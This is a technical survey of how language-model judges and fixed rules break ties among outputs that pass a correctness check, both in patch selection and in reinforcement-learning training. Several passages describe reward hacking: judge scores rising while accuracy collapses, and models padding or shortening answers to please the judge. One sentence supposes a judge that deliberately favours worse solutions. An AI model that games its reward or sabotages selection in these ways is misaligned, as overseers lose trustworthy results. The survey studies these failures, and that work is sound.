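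Apart from errors in core functionality, the flaws were about as common in patches that passed as in those that failed. Four patches is a very small sample, but the result suggests that passing the tests is little evidence of these other qualities. It also shows that a tie-breaker is limited by the patches it ranks, since it can't select a documented patch if every patch that passed lacks documentation.

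METR's later study with project maintainers was much larger, covering 296 patches by five models for 95 issues. METR didn't tell the maintainers which patches came from an AI. After adjustment for how strict the maintainers were with human work, their acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the models' pass rate on the tests. The main change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 was that attempts that would have failed the tests now passed them but had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models. At that stage, better models were producing more passing patches for tie-breakers to rank, and many of these patches differed mainly in quality.

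Quality is also hard to measure. The maintainers rejected many human patches that their projects had already merged, yet on average they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being acceptable. Whether a maintainer accepts a nearly acceptable patch depends partly on taste, so testing a tie-breaker against one maintainer's verdict on each patch will give noisy results.

A tie-breaker can select against quality even if it has no learned judge. The system in *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026) groups identical patches and chooses from the largest group. This worked less well once agents began adding tests to their patches. Tests vary more than fixes do, so patches with tests split into small groups, and the system chose patches without tests instead. Suppose five of eight patches share one fix but have different tests, and the other three share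 another fix and have no tests. The group of three wins, although most of the patches agree on the first fix. The selector unintentionally penalized tests, a part of the work that was missing or inadequate in all four passing patches that METR reviewed in 2025. One of the solutions groups patches by the fix alone, then prefers those with tests, and then those with fewer lines.

### Selection without a filter

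Judges have improved since R2E-Gym. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 nano write eight patches for each issue in SWE-bench Verified, then had a judge choose among the patches without first filtering them by tests. A single attempt solved 67.0% of issues, the judge's choices solved 76.4%, and a perfect choice would have solved 79.0%, so the judge captured 78% of the possible gain. By the same measure, the judge in R2E-Gym captured 28% alone and 55% in the best combination with tests. The comparison is rough because the models and the number of candidates differ.

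The judge also did better here with more information. On a fixed set of patches by another model, Qwen3.6-27B, access to the code repository raised the judge's accuracy on pairs of right and wrong patches from 54% to 59%, counting a tie as half right. The share of issues solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%. The published figures imply that picking patches at random would have solved about 63%.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues also prove that repetition can make a weak judge reliable. If the judge prefers the right patch with probability at least $\tfrac12 + \sigma$, the majority of $r$ independent votes is wrong with probability at most $e^{-2r\sigma^2}$. By the same reasoning, if the judge prefers the wrong patch more often than not, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong. In the GPT-5.4 nano experiment, going from one vote per pair to three raised the result from 75.5% to 76.2%,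 and further votes added little. The remaining errors probably came from consistent preferences for the wrong patch, which voting cannot correct.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues report one case in which a simple rule beat a weak judge, and another in which a judge whose preferences conflicted with correctness did worse than no selection.

Too much selection can also make a useful judge harmful. In experiments on mathematics problems, a small model wrote solutions and a classifier picked among them. The classifier had been trained to distinguish reasoning that led to right answers from reasoning that led to wrong ones. As the number of candidates grew, the accuracy of the picks often rose and then fell, as the theory of over-optimisation predicts. The candidates had not first been checked against known answers. Such a check would have prevented the fall in accuracy, but the classifier could still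 have favoured bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. A judge that deliberately favoured worse solutions could do more damage, especially when the candidates seem similar in quality, because its choices would look reasonable.

### How the first two claims hold up

The first claim, that a tie-breaker cannot let wrong answers through, holds only for outputs that failed the filter, and only if the judge is a pure tie-breaker. R2E-Gym's best version gave up that guarantee to gain 1.2 points. Wrong outputs that passed the filter got through in these experiments, though the judges tended to reduce their number. In the experiment by Li, Cao and colleagues, the final program was wrong for 46.2% of problems when it was drawn at random, 44.3% when the judge chose it, and 42.5% when the judge also saw test runs. These judges did far better than the worst case, in which a judge picks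 a wrong output whenever it can.

Only that experiment directly tests the second claim, that a tie-breaker cannot do worse than a random pick from the approved set. The judge did no worse than a random pick for any of the four models, though it did no better for one of them. R2E-Gym's tests-alone result is a similar control if ties were broken arbitrarily. Sunkaraneni and colleagues compare their judge with a single attempt, which amounts to a random pick from candidates that no test has filtered. Their misaligned judge shows that real selectors can do worse than chance, but not how often this happens once tests have filtered the candidates.

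All of these comparisons count only correct answers, so they don't show whether the working patch a judge picks is easier to maintain than a random one. Maintainability is where a judge's preference for style should do the most harm. A developer could test this by giving maintainers the judge's choice and a randomly chosen passing patch for each issue, without saying which is which. If maintainers accept about half of such patches, reliably detecting a ten-point difference in acceptance rate would take roughly 400 patches of each kind, more than METR's maintainers reviewed in total.

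## Training experiments that rank only the correct answers

A model trained with a tie-breaker may learn to write whatever the tie-breaker favours, even though wrong answers get no reward. Since 2025 several groups have trained models this way, mostly on mathematics problems with known answers. Most wanted to know whether ranking the correct answers makes a model more accurate, and few checked what else changed.

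### What the filter alone can teach

The best argument for a tie-breaker is that without one, a model's reasoning can increasingly contradict its final answers. When Jia and colleagues trained an image-and-text model on answer correctness alone, such contradictions rose from 6% of all responses, right or wrong, at step 60 to 19% at step 140. They also tracked *reliability-conditioned accuracy*, the share of responses that are right and have reasoning that supports the answer. It peaked at about 51% between steps 20 and 30, then fell back to roughly its starting level.

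About 80% of the test questions were multiple-choice. On these, the reasoning typically arrived at one option, but the model then gave the letter of another. The filter rewards a correct letter whether the model solved the problem or got the letter by luck.

The filter doesn't always have this effect. Jia and colleagues also trained the same starting model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems in plain text, again with the filter alone. On the same image-and-text tests, contradictions fell from 5.0% to 3.4%, and reliability-conditioned accuracy rose from 47.2% to 50.7%. The two sets of training problems differ in many ways, so the cause of the different results is unclear, but the comparison suggests that a tie-breaker can help more where bad reasoning often passes the filter.

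### Ranking correct answers side by side

To reduce the contradictions, Jia and colleagues designed Groupwise Ranking Reward, which shows a judge all the correct answers to a prompt at once. The judge sorts them into tiers and can put several in the same tier. An answer scores one point for each correct answer in a lower tier and half a point for each other answer in its own tier. The method divides this total by the number of other correct answers, then subtracts the group's average score. It adds the resulting bonus, between −0.5 and +0.5, to the filter's mark of 1.

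Suppose four of eight answers are correct, and the judge puts A first, B and C level in the middle, and D last. GRPO, the training algorithm that compares each answer with the rest of its group, then gives these advantages:

| Answer | Score | Bonus | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.5 | 1.5 | +1.67 |
| B and C | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.84 |
| D | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Each wrong answer | none | 0 | 0 | −0.84 |

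With the filter alone, all four correct answers would have had an advantage of 0.94. The ranking reduces D's advantage to zero, so the model learns nothing from D. If five or more of the eight answers were correct, a correct answer alone in last place would have a negative advantage, and training would make it less likely. The bonus is large enough for this to happen whether or not the group also contains incorrect answers.

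Niu and colleagues guard against this in RLRR, their method that ranks answers by correctness, then length, then a judge's preference. They keep every correct answer's advantage at or above −0.001 and every wrong answer's at or below +0.001. For a group of four correct answers with RLRR's rank bonus of up to 0.1, GRPO gives advantages of 1.07, 0.54, −0.45 and −1.17, and the limit changes the last two to −0.001. The model still moves towards the top-ranked answers, but training barely penalises the others. The limit also helps when every answer is wrong, because training then barely reinforces the judge's favourite.

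Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each of four rewards and tested it on 2,500 problems from five benchmarks:

| Training reward | Accuracy | Reliability-conditioned accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| Filter alone | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| Filter and a process reward model | 49.1% | 46.8% |
| Filter and a judge scoring each answer separately | 53.8% | 52.3% |
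| Filter and a judge ranking the correct answers | 55.9% | 54.7% |

A *process reward model* scores each step of the reasoning. Training with one left the model no more accurate than it was at the start, so adding this judge cancelled the whole benefit of the filter. But the process reward model wasn't acting as a tie-breaker, because it also rewarded wrong answers. In the formula that Jia and colleagues give, only the ranking bonus is limited to correct answers. The judge that scored each answer separately could give a wrong answer up to a full point, so a wrong answer with convincing reasoning could earn as much as a right answer with worthless reasoning.

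The last two rows used the same judge, a 20-billion-parameter open model from OpenAI. In one, the judge ranked only correct answers, with the reference answer in its instructions. In the other, it scored both correct and wrong answers without comparing them and had no reference. Any of these differences could explain the 2.4-point gap in reliability-conditioned accuracy. The exact conversion from ranks to rewards seems to matter less, since four versions gave results between 53.2% and 54.7%.

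Jia and colleagues also argue that ranking answers is more consistent than scoring them separately. When they repeated the judging four times on the answers to 500 prompts, the rewards varied about 38% less with ranking. However, a wrong answer's ranking bonus is always zero, so if their average includes wrong answers, part of the reduction is automatic.

The model that measured reliability was also a judge, and Jia and colleagues found that it made two recurring mistakes. It couldn't see the image, so it sometimes reported a contradiction when the image showed which letter went with which option. It also sometimes missed a late change of answer and treated an earlier answer as the final one. A more serious possibility is that training against one judge taught the model to write reasoning that another judge rates as consistent. On open-ended questions, accuracy was 44.7% with either the filter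 alone or the ranking reward, while the contradiction rate was 14.7% with the filter alone and 2.8% with the ranking. The judge's verdicts are therefore the only evidence of improvement on those questions. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy also rose, from 55.8% to 58.7%, and a judge's preferences can't explain that increase.

### Ranking the failed answers too

HERO, the method Tao and colleagues developed at Meta, ranks the failed answers as well as the correct ones but keeps the two groups apart. If $s$ is the judge's score for an answer, the reward is

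$$
\text{reward} =
\begin{cases}
-\alpha + 2\alpha z & \text{if the answer failed the filter,}\\
(1-\beta) + 2\beta z & \text{if it passed,}
\end{cases}
\qquad
z = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon}.
$$

The minimum and maximum are taken over the answers to the same prompt that got the same result from the filter, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. On problems that are easy to check, Tao and colleagues set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.05, so failed answers receive between −0.05 and 0.05 and correct ones between 0.95 and 1.05. Rescaling stretches the judge's scores to fill the whole range, however close they are. If only two answers are correct and the judge gives them 3.00 and 3.01, they receive 0.95 and 1.05, just as they would with scores of 1 and 9.

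Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems that the filter could check. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model for mathematics as the judge.

| Training reward | Four easy-to-check benchmarks | Two hard-to-check benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Filter alone | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |

On the hard-to-check benchmarks, GPT-4o decided whether an answer matched the reference. The separate bands seem to matter. Tao and colleagues also tried a simple weighted sum of the filter's mark and the judge's score, and the best of three weightings reached 58.7% on the easy-to-check benchmarks, barely better than the filter alone.

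Training on a judge's scores without a correctness filter can make accuracy collapse. In one experiment on hard-to-check problems, the reward model's average score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, while accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and near zero by step 150. Accuracy didn't collapse in training on checkable problems. After training on hard-to-check problems, HERO reached 80.0% on MATH500, and the judge-only model in the main comparison reached 79.6%. The judge-only score was presumably measured before any collapse, so the final scores alone understate the risk of one.

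Most of HERO's gains apparently came from ranking the failed answers, so they are weaker evidence about tie-breaking than they seem. When Tao and colleagues ranked the failed answers and gave every correct answer the same reward, the model scored 61.4% on the easy-to-check benchmarks and 68.4% on hard-to-check problems, compared with 59.4% and 62.2% in another arm. They don't identify that arm in the text. It can't be the filter alone, which scored 58.3% on the easy-to-check benchmarks and 61.0% on HardVerify-Math, the hard-to-check set these tests appear to use. The accompanying graph contrasts ranking the failed answers with ranking the correct ones, so the other arm probably ranked only the correct answers. If so, a true tie-breaker added about one point to the filter's score on each test, while ranking the failed answers added about three points on the easy-to-check benchmarks and seven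 on the hard-to-check problems.

Ranking failed answers can help for two reasons. First, filters reject some correct answers, often because of their format, and a judge can move these to the top of the failed band. On 750 answers to hard-to-check problems, the filter behind HERO accepted no wrong answers but recognised only 68% of the right ones. Second, when every answer fails, ranking them can still give the model something to learn from. The second reason probably matters more here, since Tao and colleagues ran this test with training problems that the filter could check.

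A judge with 72 billion parameters, about ten times larger, brought no clear gain. On the easy-to-check benchmarks, accuracy was 62.8% with the larger judge and 62.0% with the smaller one. On HardVerify-Math, which has only 250 problems, it was 71.4% with the larger judge and 73.2% with the smaller one. A larger judge may be better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the filter already does that. Tao and colleagues found that in a typical group, the smaller judge scored a correct answer above a wrong one 92% of the time, though in about one group in seven it did little better than chance. They didn't test whether either judge could recognise the better of two correct answers.

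HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a weight that is larger when the judge's scores vary more. Tao and colleagues credit this weighting with raising accuracy from 60.8% to 62.0%. But GRPO divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, which cancels any weight they share. The weighting can have had an effect only if they applied it after that division or left the division out, and otherwise the gain was chance.

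Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, use a judge in exactly the groups where a tie-breaker has no role. Their method follows the filter when a group is mixed and turns to a process reward model only when every answer has failed. When every answer is correct, they deliberately leave the judge off because they regard the problem as solved. Averaging their results over six benchmarks gives these figures for a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

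| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Filter alone | 24.8% |
| Judge's step scores alone | 21.7% |
| Filter, with step scores only when every answer failed (VeriGate) | 27.8% |
| Judge's overall score alone | 10.0% |
| Filter, with overall score only when every answer failed | 26.7% |

Restricting the judge to all-failed groups helped far more than scoring individual steps. But the evidence for the 3-point gain over the filter is weak. About 70% of the gain came from one small set of competition problems, and a filter-only run without GRPO's division by the standard deviation averaged 26.6%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain was 1.6 points. Agrawal and colleagues didn't test the judge on groups where every answer was correct, so we can't tell from their results whether a tie-breaker would have helped or hurt.

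### Against a random tie-breaker

Among these experiments, only *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* includes a comparison with a random order of the correct answers. Gwak and Ritter tested two scores, each computed from the probabilities that the model gave to possible next words, so no separate judge was involved. Without the random-order control, a gain in the other experiments might come from the judge's preferences or simply from giving correct answers different rewards.

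The confidence score is higher when the model concentrates its probability on a few words. The entropy score divides the answer into 32 equal parts and is higher when the model's uncertainty varies widely over the whole answer but changes little from one part to the next.

They had a 1.7-billion-parameter model solve past problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and kept only the correct solutions. They then trained the model on these in two ways. First, they paired the highest- and lowest-scoring correct solutions to each problem and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring one. For the control, they paired correct solutions at random and chose the preferred one at random. Second, they fine-tuned the model on all the correct solutions, giving more weight to higher-scoring ones. The control for this method weighted every solution equally. The table shows average accuracy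 on four benchmarks.

| Tie-breaker | Preference pairs | Weighted fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.91% | 25.91% |
| Random pairs or equal weights | 27.78% | 27.56% |
| Confidence score | 26.82% | 28.14% |
| Entropy score | 29.03% | 29.49% |

Training on random preferences worked better than training on preferences from the confidence score. It also improved on the starting model by almost two points, although a random order contains no information about quality. Gwak and Ritter had briefly fine-tuned the model on the solutions before the preference training, but this had little effect. Nearly all of the later improvement came from AIME 2026, where accuracy rose from 30.7% to 38.0%. That benchmark has 30 problems, so the rise amounts to about two problems, but the average gives it the same weight as a benchmark with 272.

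The entropy score's lead over random pairs was 1.25 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.90 to 3.47. Among the comparisons with a random or equal-weight control, only the fine-tuning gain of 1.93 points has an interval that excludes zero, from 0.44 to 3.44. But when each problem counts equally instead of each benchmark, that gain falls to 0.98 points and its interval includes zero. The intervals do not include variation between training runs.

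Gwak and Ritter also used the scores in reinforcement learning on the 30 AIME 2026 problems, with the model's own majority answer in place of a known correct answer. This filter is weaker because the majority can be wrong. They ran the control that shuffles the bonuses among the answers that agree with the majority. On the three mathematics and science benchmarks where they report this control, average accuracy was 31.6% without a tie-breaker, 33.8% with the entropy score and 33.5% with the same bonuses shuffled. Almost all the improvement remained after shuffling. Shuffled bonuses are unrelated to the answers and can't teach a model to prefer better reasoning, so most of the gain was probably chance or a side effect of the extra updates.

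An outside judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, rated correct solutions for validity, completeness, consistency and relevance, without knowing which score had selected them. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, solutions selected by the confidence score had a win rate against random correct solutions 13.2 percentage points above their loss rate, while those selected by the entropy score had a win rate 7.7 points below their loss rate. But in both kinds of training on past AIME problems, the confidence score gave a smaller gain than the entropy score.

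Picking better-looking solutions and picking better training examples may therefore be different skills. The evidence is weak, though, because the accuracy differences are small, the rated solutions weren't the ones used for training, and the order reversed when Gwak and Ritter used reinforcement learning on another set of problems (30.3% for confidence, 29.6% for entropy). They also didn't have the judge rate what the trained models wrote, so they could have missed it if training on well-reasoned solutions improved the model's reasoning without making its final answers more accurate.

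A result from Niu and colleagues also suggests that the choice of judge makes little difference. On a 7-billion-parameter model, RLRR averaged 32.1% with a judge they built to rank several answers together and 31.9% with an ordinary reward model. Plain GRPO, which used no judge, averaged 31.3%.

### Rules with a known bias

A learned judge's preferences are hard to list in advance, but a rule such as "prefer the shortest correct answer" has only one, and anyone can measure whether the trained model has learned it.

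Yang, Lin and Yu (2025), in *Think When You Need*, compare every pair of answers in a group. A correct answer gains 5 points against a wrong one, which loses 5. When both are correct, the shorter gains 1 and the longer loses 1. If six of eight answers are correct, the wrong ones get −30 each and the correct ones get 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15, from longest to shortest. Only the order of lengths counts among correct answers, so an answer one token shorter than its neighbour gains as much as one 3,000 tokens shorter.

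Yang and colleagues also add two imaginary answers to each group, one wrong and one correct but as long as possible, so that correct answers still gain something when all the real answers are correct. But in such a group, the imaginary answers add the same 6 points to every real answer. GRPO subtracts the average, so these points cancel out and length alone determines the advantages.

In this case the bias seems to have been harmless. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers on five benchmarks were 30% shorter than with ordinary training, and its average accuracy was 49.8% instead of 49.4%. Answers were 42% shorter on MATH 500 and only 23% shorter on the harder AIME 2024. But the largest reduction, about 50%, was on Minerva, where the model was right only about a quarter of the time.

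*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* tested a similar rule, with a very different outcome. The rule gave correct answers a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity and did not penalize wrong answers for length. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 and average length in tokens for two training runs that differed only in their random seed.

| Training step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 88.8%, 5,553 tokens | 88.8%, 5,553 tokens |
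| 400 | 88.6%, 4,678 tokens | 87.8%, 2,778 tokens |
| 800 | 87.0%, 2,977 tokens | 67.8%, 970 tokens |
| 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 tokens | 59.6%, 591 tokens |

Run B lost 29 points of accuracy, although only correct answers received the brevity bonus and no wrong answer could outscore a correct one. The model was probably rewarded most for short reasoning on problems where that was enough, and then reasoned just as briefly on problems where it wasn't. The filter could reject the resulting wrong answers, but it couldn't prevent the model from learning to reason too briefly. A tie-breaker can therefore train a model to give more wrong answers even if it never ranks a wrong answer above a correct one.

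At step 400, Run B had halved the length of its answers and lost only one point of accuracy, so a developer might have thought it was the better run. Two runs are too few to estimate how often such a collapse happens, but they are enough to show that one successful run is weak evidence that a rule is safe. The paper's remedy compares each answer's length with a running average for correct answers and reduces the bonus when accuracy drops. On MATH-500, this cut length by 62% and kept accuracy close to the starting model's.

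RLRR applies length less strictly. It groups correct answers into steps of 2,048 tokens, so answers of 2,100 and 4,000 tokens count as equally long, and the judge decides between them. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the length rule increased length by about 5%, from 6,013 to 6,317 tokens, and barely changed average accuracy (from 47.1% to 47.2%). Removing correctness from the ranking lowered accuracy to 45.7%.

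### Which experiments measured a change in style

The experiments with brevity rules contradict the claim that a tie-breaker cannot teach a model the judge's preferences. In each one, the model learned to write shorter answers despite the correctness filter. The experiments with learned judges mostly lack the measurements that would show whether the same happened there.

| Method | Also rewards failed answers | Random control | Change measured besides accuracy |
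|---|---|---|---|
| HERO | Yes | No | None |
| Groupwise Ranking Reward | No | No | Contradictory reasoning |
| Confidence and entropy scores | No | Yes | None in style or length |
| VeriGate | Only failed answers | No | Length and wording of overrated wrong answers |
| RLRR | Yes, within a tight limit | No | Length |
| Shortest-correct rules | No | No | Length |

Readers can't tell from HERO's published results whether its model kept its style or began to fill every solution with headings and confident restatements. The results for Groupwise Ranking Reward have the same limitation, except that they would reveal contradictions. Gwak and Ritter leave open whether the entropy score adds anything useful beyond an answer's length.

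RLRR's length figures don't show whether its judge favours long answers either. Its models write shorter answers than ordinary GRPO produces, but the length rule ranks above the judge and hides any such preference. Without the length rule, answers were 5% longer, which could mean that the judge favoured length or only that nothing was keeping answers short.

A learned judge's influence shows most clearly in wrong answers. Agrawal and colleagues examined a model trained on a process reward model's overall score, with no filter. The wrong answers that this judge rated highly were longer, had more steps and repeated stock words more often than those it rated poorly. After training on hard problems, the model's answers averaged 0.51 on the judge used in training but only 0.03 on a different process reward model. VeriGate's answers averaged 0.20 and 0.14 on the same two judges. Both models were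 right less than 2% of the time, so the higher score on the training judge reflected almost no extra skill. A filter would have given those wrong answers no reward, but it would have passed long, formulaic answers that happened to be right, and a tie-breaking judge with the same preferences would have ranked them first.

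## Developers' reports and models that judge their own work

Companies that train AI models also filter outputs and then rank those that pass, using a judge or fixed rules. Their technical reports often cover larger models than the experiments above, but they rarely include a random pick as a control. They also leave out basic details. Lambert notes that the literature contains little about how developers choose prompts and reward models for rejection sampling.

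### Where developers filter and then rank

Four published systems closely fit the pattern of using an unreliable judge to choose among outputs that already passed a correctness check. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used this method to make training data. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* describes the method behind Claude's highest scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, and Anthropic later used the same method for Claude Sonnet 4.5. CodeMonkeys, a research system from Stanford Scaling Intelligence, also repairs software. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) trains models to answer questions about the weather.

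| System | Filter | Tie-breaker | Candidates | Use of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, languages other than English | Response matches the prompt's language and script | Reward model | Usually 10 to 30 | Training |
| Claude, "high compute" scores | The project's visible regression tests | Internal scoring model | "Multiple" | Benchmark answer |
| CodeMonkeys | Model-written tests, keeping the best three patches | Model-driven selection step | 10 | Benchmark answer |
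| Zephyrus-R1 | Full marks for the answer, use of the required tool, valid format | Fixed rules | Several, with at most two kept | Training |

Selection raised the share of issues solved from 72.5% to 79.4% for Claude Opus 4, from 72.7% to 80.2% for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 77.2% to 82.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Regression tests show whether a patch breaks an existing feature, but usually not whether it fixes the new issue. Many of the patches that pass can therefore be wrong, and the scoring model can raise the solve rate by avoiding them. Anthropic gives no result for a random pick from the patches that passed, so the scoring model's effect can't be separated from the filter's. Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* notes that users had no access to this set-up. It also quotes Anthropic as using the scoring model on benchmarks of command-line work, science questions and competition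 mathematics, with no mention of a filter.

Zephyrus-R1 has no learned judge. It uses rules to choose among the attempts that pass, favoring fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses. An attempt in which the model breaks and then repairs its own code can pass, but it ranks below one that ran without errors. The selected data may therefore contain few examples of recovering from a mistake, which is a useful skill for an agent. As the model improves, more attempts pass, so the rules have a larger effect on which ones are selected. The 4-billion-parameter model got full marks with the required tool on 31.7% of its attempts, and the 27-billion-parameter model did so on 55.0%.

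Meta also used earlier versions of Llama 3 as judges to filter coding examples. The models gave each example one mark for correctness and one for style, and Meta kept only examples that earned both. Benchmark results fell at first, mainly because the filter removed too many examples with hard prompts. Meta then revised some of the hardest examples until they passed. A tie-breaker avoids this failure because it always leaves at least one approved output for each prompt.

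*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, explains why rejection sampling and reinforcement learning need different judges. When rejection sampling has plenty of candidates, the judge only has to recognise outputs above some threshold. In reinforcement learning, it must rank outputs consistently and give clearly different scores to outputs of different quality. A tie-breaker must do the same, and a developer who has tested a judge only as a filter doesn't know whether it can.

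Other well-known pipelines use correctness checks and judges separately. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a round of rejection sampling after the first reinforcement learning on reasoning. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), this round produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added 200,000 others for skills such as writing. DeepSeek had also tried process reward models but dropped them, partly because such a learned reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking". In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the stage that trains the model to fix software issues uses a pass/fail reward from tests. Training on human preferences uses a generative reward model, a judge that reasons in words before it scores.

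### A tie-breaker in NVIDIA's preference training

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives an exact formula for breaking ties. The model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and a generative reward model compares each response with the next one in a circle. This takes 16 comparisons, where comparing every pair would take 120. The judge gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also gives the pair a ranking score $s_r$, from 1 if the first response is far better to 6 if the second is. When the helpfulness scores are equal, NVIDIA adjusts them:

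$$s_i \leftarrow s_i + (3.5 - s_r), \qquad s_j \leftarrow s_j + (s_r - 3.5).$$

If both responses have a helpfulness score of 4 and the ranking score is 2, the first response's score becomes 5.5 and the second's becomes 2.5, a gap of three points. Two responses with helpfulness scores of 4 and 3 get no adjustment, so their gap stays at one point. A pair that the judge scored as equal can therefore end up further apart than a pair it scored differently. If ranking scores are whole numbers, the judge also can't leave a tie, because the adjustment always creates a gap of at least one point.

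NVIDIA has the judge compare each pair in both orders. If the judge simply prefers whichever response comes first, the two adjustments cancel, but swapping the order doesn't remove a preference for a style feature. This stage has no correctness filter, so the formula separates responses that the judge considers equally helpful, whether or not they are correct.

### Length controls as evidence of drift

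When NVIDIA trained on these scores alone, responses could quickly become longer. NVIDIA therefore added a bonus for brevity. For a response whose reasoning has length $\ell_i$, the developers calculate

$$w_i = 1 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}},$$

where the minimum and maximum come from the same group of 16. They subtract the group's average $w$, multiply by 0.5 and add the result to the reward, then do the same for the length of the final answer. The response with the shortest reasoning gets another 0.5 if its original reward was in roughly the top fifth of the group, and so does the one with the shortest answer. A response that is shortest on both counts and earns both bonuses therefore gains two points on one that is longest on both. As in HERO, the scaling ignores how large the differences are. If the reasoning in a group runs from 1,000 to 1,010 tokens, the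 shortest still gains half a point on the longest.

NVIDIA says the growth in length was not reward hacking, because most of it was in the reasoning and the judge received only the final answer. The judge therefore could not have rewarded long reasoning directly, but the model may still have used the extra reasoning to write answers that scored higher. NVIDIA's explanation doesn't show whether those answers were better. With the controls, verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy, so much of the extra text was probably unnecessary.

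A length control or style rule is weak evidence that a judge has caused drift. It shows that developers noticed or expected a problem, but the cause could be the judge, the starting model, the prompts or the filter. Meta, for example, removed or rewrote Llama 3 training examples with too many emojis and exclamation marks, and limited the share that contained phrases such as "I'm sorry". The reward model may have favoured these patterns, or the starting model may already have had them. Only an ablation, a second run that differs in one component, can distinguish between these explanations.

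A correctness check can change a model's style even without a judge. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) trained a model for English and eight Indian languages on four kinds of checkable task. Mathematics, science and instruction following improved. But the rewards did not require the user's language, and on a test of finding answers in Indian-language passages, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. In a separate, unreleased experiment, a reward for answering in the right language got the model to use the user's language again. A tie-breaker that preferred answers in the user's language might also have helped.

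Longer responses aren't always padded. After reinforcement learning, the model in *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) wrote much longer reasoning and answers. The researchers suspected reward hacking and added a penalty that began at 8,000 tokens and cut the reward to zero at 16,000. The reasoning became much shorter, but accuracy fell from 24.6% to 20.9%, so some of the length had apparently been useful.

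*LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) had the opposite problem. When the researchers rewarded only a correct final label, the model's reasoning became much shorter after about 70 steps, and it began to guess. They then added a reward for length, and the model filled its entire context with repetitive nonsense. They proposed giving the length bonus only when the final label is correct. This removes the reward for nonsense that ends in a wrong label but still rewards padding in correct responses, so length becomes a tie-breaker among them.

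A length penalty meant for failed responses can also become a tie-breaker among correct ones. In one run from *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), a response longer than 32,768 tokens loses up to 0.25 if its reward is at or below its group's average. When every response in a group passes with the same reward, each one is exactly at the average, so the rule as written also penalises long correct responses. The training algorithm does not divide by the group's standard deviation, so the penalty keeps its intended size. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents with a judge that compares their answers with a reference answer, also leaves out this division. Its developers found that repeated judgments varied slightly and did not want to amplify the variation.

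### How a model judges its own work

For the booking function, a self-critique pipeline that filters first would work like this:

1. **Generate.** The model writes 16 programs.
2. **Check.** The system runs the unit tests, and six programs pass.
3. **Critique.** A copy of the model reads the six and describes their strengths and faults.
4. **Rank.** The copy orders the six, using its critiques or direct comparisons.
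5. **Retrain.** The developer trains the model on the winner, or gives all six rewards according to rank, then starts again with the new model.

The developer can keep the original copy as the judge or replace it with the new model after each round. The choice matters if the judge favors text similar to what it would have written, because some of the six programs will be more typical of the model than others.

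Suppose the model writes 60% of its programs in one style and 40% in another, and both styles are equally good and equally likely to pass. The judge favours the style it uses more itself, by a factor equal to the square root of the ratio between the two shares. In the first round that factor is $\sqrt{60/40}$, or about 1.22. If each new model reproduces the selected programs exactly, the share of the common style grows as follows:

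| Rounds of training | Judge replaced each round | Original judge kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 3 | 80% | 73% |
| 5 | 96% | 81% |

Replacing the judge speeds up the change because the judge's preference strengthens along with the model's habit. Keeping the original judge slows the change but doesn't stop it.

A second problem is that a model that often makes a mistake when writing code may well overlook it when judging. Suppose 40% of the approved programs rearrange the user's original list, a side effect that no test checks. A judge that reliably noticed this would return such a program only when all six had the fault, which happens 0.4% of the time, while a judge that never noticed would return one 40% of the time, the same as a random draw. If the faulty programs also look shorter and cleaner, the judge that misses the fault will do worse than a random draw.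 A second model with different habits could therefore be a better tie-breaker, even if it is no more capable overall.

### Experiments with self-generated rewards

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) used a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. The model wrote research plans, and the copy graded them against rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each task. In early runs the plans became much longer. The researchers attribute this to two incentives, that a longer plan has more chances to satisfy a criterion and that AI judges tend to favour length. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence for the first incentive from another experiment with rubrics. In that experiment, criteria that required something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer responses satisfied more of them. There was no such link with length for criteria that required something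 to be absent.

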